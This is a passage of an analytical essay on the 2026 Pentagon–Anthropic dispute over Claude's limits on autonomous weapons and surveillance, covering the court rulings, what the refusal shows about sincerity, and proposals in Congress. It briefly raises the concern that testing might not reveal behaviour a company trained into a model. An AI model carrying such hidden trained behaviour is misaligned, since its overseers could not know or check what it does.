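The Pentagon also had a practical concern. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits, which would be unworkable in combat. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the executive's question raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

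Anthropic accepted that the government makes military decisions, but it claimed the right to decide what it sells and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its case is stronger on weapons than on surveillance, because a developer knows a good deal about how its model fails, much as an engine maker knows the speed at which its engine becomes unsafe. On surveillance, Anthropic was partly judging what the law ought to be, which elected politicians normally decide.

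But the "any lawful use" rule came from a memorandum by Hegseth, not from Congress. In practice, the executive branch would also usually be the first to judge which uses are lawful. The democratic argument would be more persuasive if Congress had considered these two uses and chosen to allow them.

Neither side disputed that the Pentagon could buy its AI elsewhere. By the time the case reached court, the main question was whether the Pentagon could also punish a supplier for saying no.

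### The court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts reached opposite conclusions about them.

| | Law of 2010 (section 3252) | Law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Meaning of the risk | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
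| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Next step | The government was expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She also set aside Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The appeals court majority in Washington said it had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law, Bot Mutiny reports, but the two courts disagreed about the government's motive.

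Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The Washington majority replied that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training. Both points are correct. The majority's concern is reasonable, because testing might not reveal everything a company has trained a model to do. But it applies to every AI supplier, and the government had conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

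By 20 November the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought it probably would. No decision had been reported by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law still appears to be in force.

### What the refusal reveals about Anthropic

Anthropic kept its promise against its own commercial interest, which is one of the five signs of sincerity. It knew on 26 February that it might lose its Pentagon work and be designated a risk. If it saw only a 10 per cent chance of a designation that would cost it $3 billion, the expected loss would have been $300 million, more than the full value of its two-year agreement. The refusal is therefore much better evidence of sincerity than Google's pledge was in the years when no large contract seemed to depend on it.

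A less flattering explanation is that a reputation for principle may help Anthropic win customers and recruit researchers. A critic in Small Wars Journal also calls the company's virtue "selective" because it keeps selling technology that it expects to put many people out of work. Both points may be fair, but the benefits of a good reputation would still give the company a reason to keep its promise.

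The evidence also applies only to these two limits. In the same month, Anthropic made the strictest promises in its safety framework depend on what its rivals do. And because it objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, it could supply models for them without breaking its word once it judged the models reliable enough.

Anthropic's limits applied only to its own products, and the Pentagon needed just one other capable supplier. OpenAI and xAI both accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer. OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It had reportedly agreed with the Pentagon on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. By September, 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic's models (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses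 viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), and the Pentagon expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

The refusal therefore probably changed which company did the work more than it changed what the Pentagon could do. It might have had more effect if Claude had been far better than its rivals, or if all the suppliers had insisted on the same limits.

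Other companies may now be less willing to limit military use publicly. The theory of costly promises usually assumes a penalty for breaking one, but the government punished Anthropic for keeping its promise. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. If the ruling stands, fewer companies will set public limits, though those that do will send a stronger signal than before. It will also be harder to tell whether a company that says nothing is indifferent or afraid.

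### What a foreign government could infer

The Pentagon's refusal to rule out autonomous weapons may give a rival only weak evidence that it planned to use them in ways Anthropic would not allow. An administration with no such plans could also have refused, because it didn't want suppliers to set any limits. Suppose a foreign ministry thinks it equally likely that the administration has such plans or doesn't, and that an administration with them would refuse 95 per cent of the time and one without them 70 per cent. The refusal should then raise its estimate that the United States has such plans from 50 per cent to only about 58 per cent.

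The administration's punishment of Anthropic is more significant than the company's refusal. If the administration had only wanted a different supplier, it could have let the agreement end and accepted Anthropic's help with the transition. Instead, it showed every American company that refusing could bring punishment. A rival country should therefore give little weight to companies' ethics codes when predicting how the American armed forces will behave.

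The surveillance limit provides almost no evidence of restraint towards other countries, because it protected only Americans. In his statement, Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work and spoke of defeating "autocratic adversaries", which would do little to reassure the Chinese government.

The lawsuits were somewhat useful to foreign governments, which could read official emails and contract terms that the Pentagon would not normally publish, and see a judge block an order from the president. However, Anthropic did not ask either court to make the Pentagon accept the company's limits, so even a complete victory would not have restricted how the United States uses AI in war.

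### Did the dispute lead to proposals in Congress?

Two days after the refusal, Amodei argued in an interview that Congress should set formal guardrails (The Singju Post, 2026). Anthropic had a commercial as well as a principled interest in this, because a law binding every company would stop rivals from winning contracts by accepting the prohibited uses.

Less than four months later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft rules on autonomous weapons. The dispute had put the subject in the news and may have helped the rules win support, but their central wording comes from the much older Directive 3000.09. The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still allow some of the weapons that Anthropic refused to support, and it does not address surveillance of Americans.

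If the dispute did help the bill, it did so because a voluntary limit had failed in public. This fits the surveys by Malhotra and colleagues, in which narrow programmes did little to reduce demand for a law. The Pentagon could not avoid a law by changing suppliers. A law would also meet the government's main objection to Anthropic's limits, since elected politicians would have set the rule.
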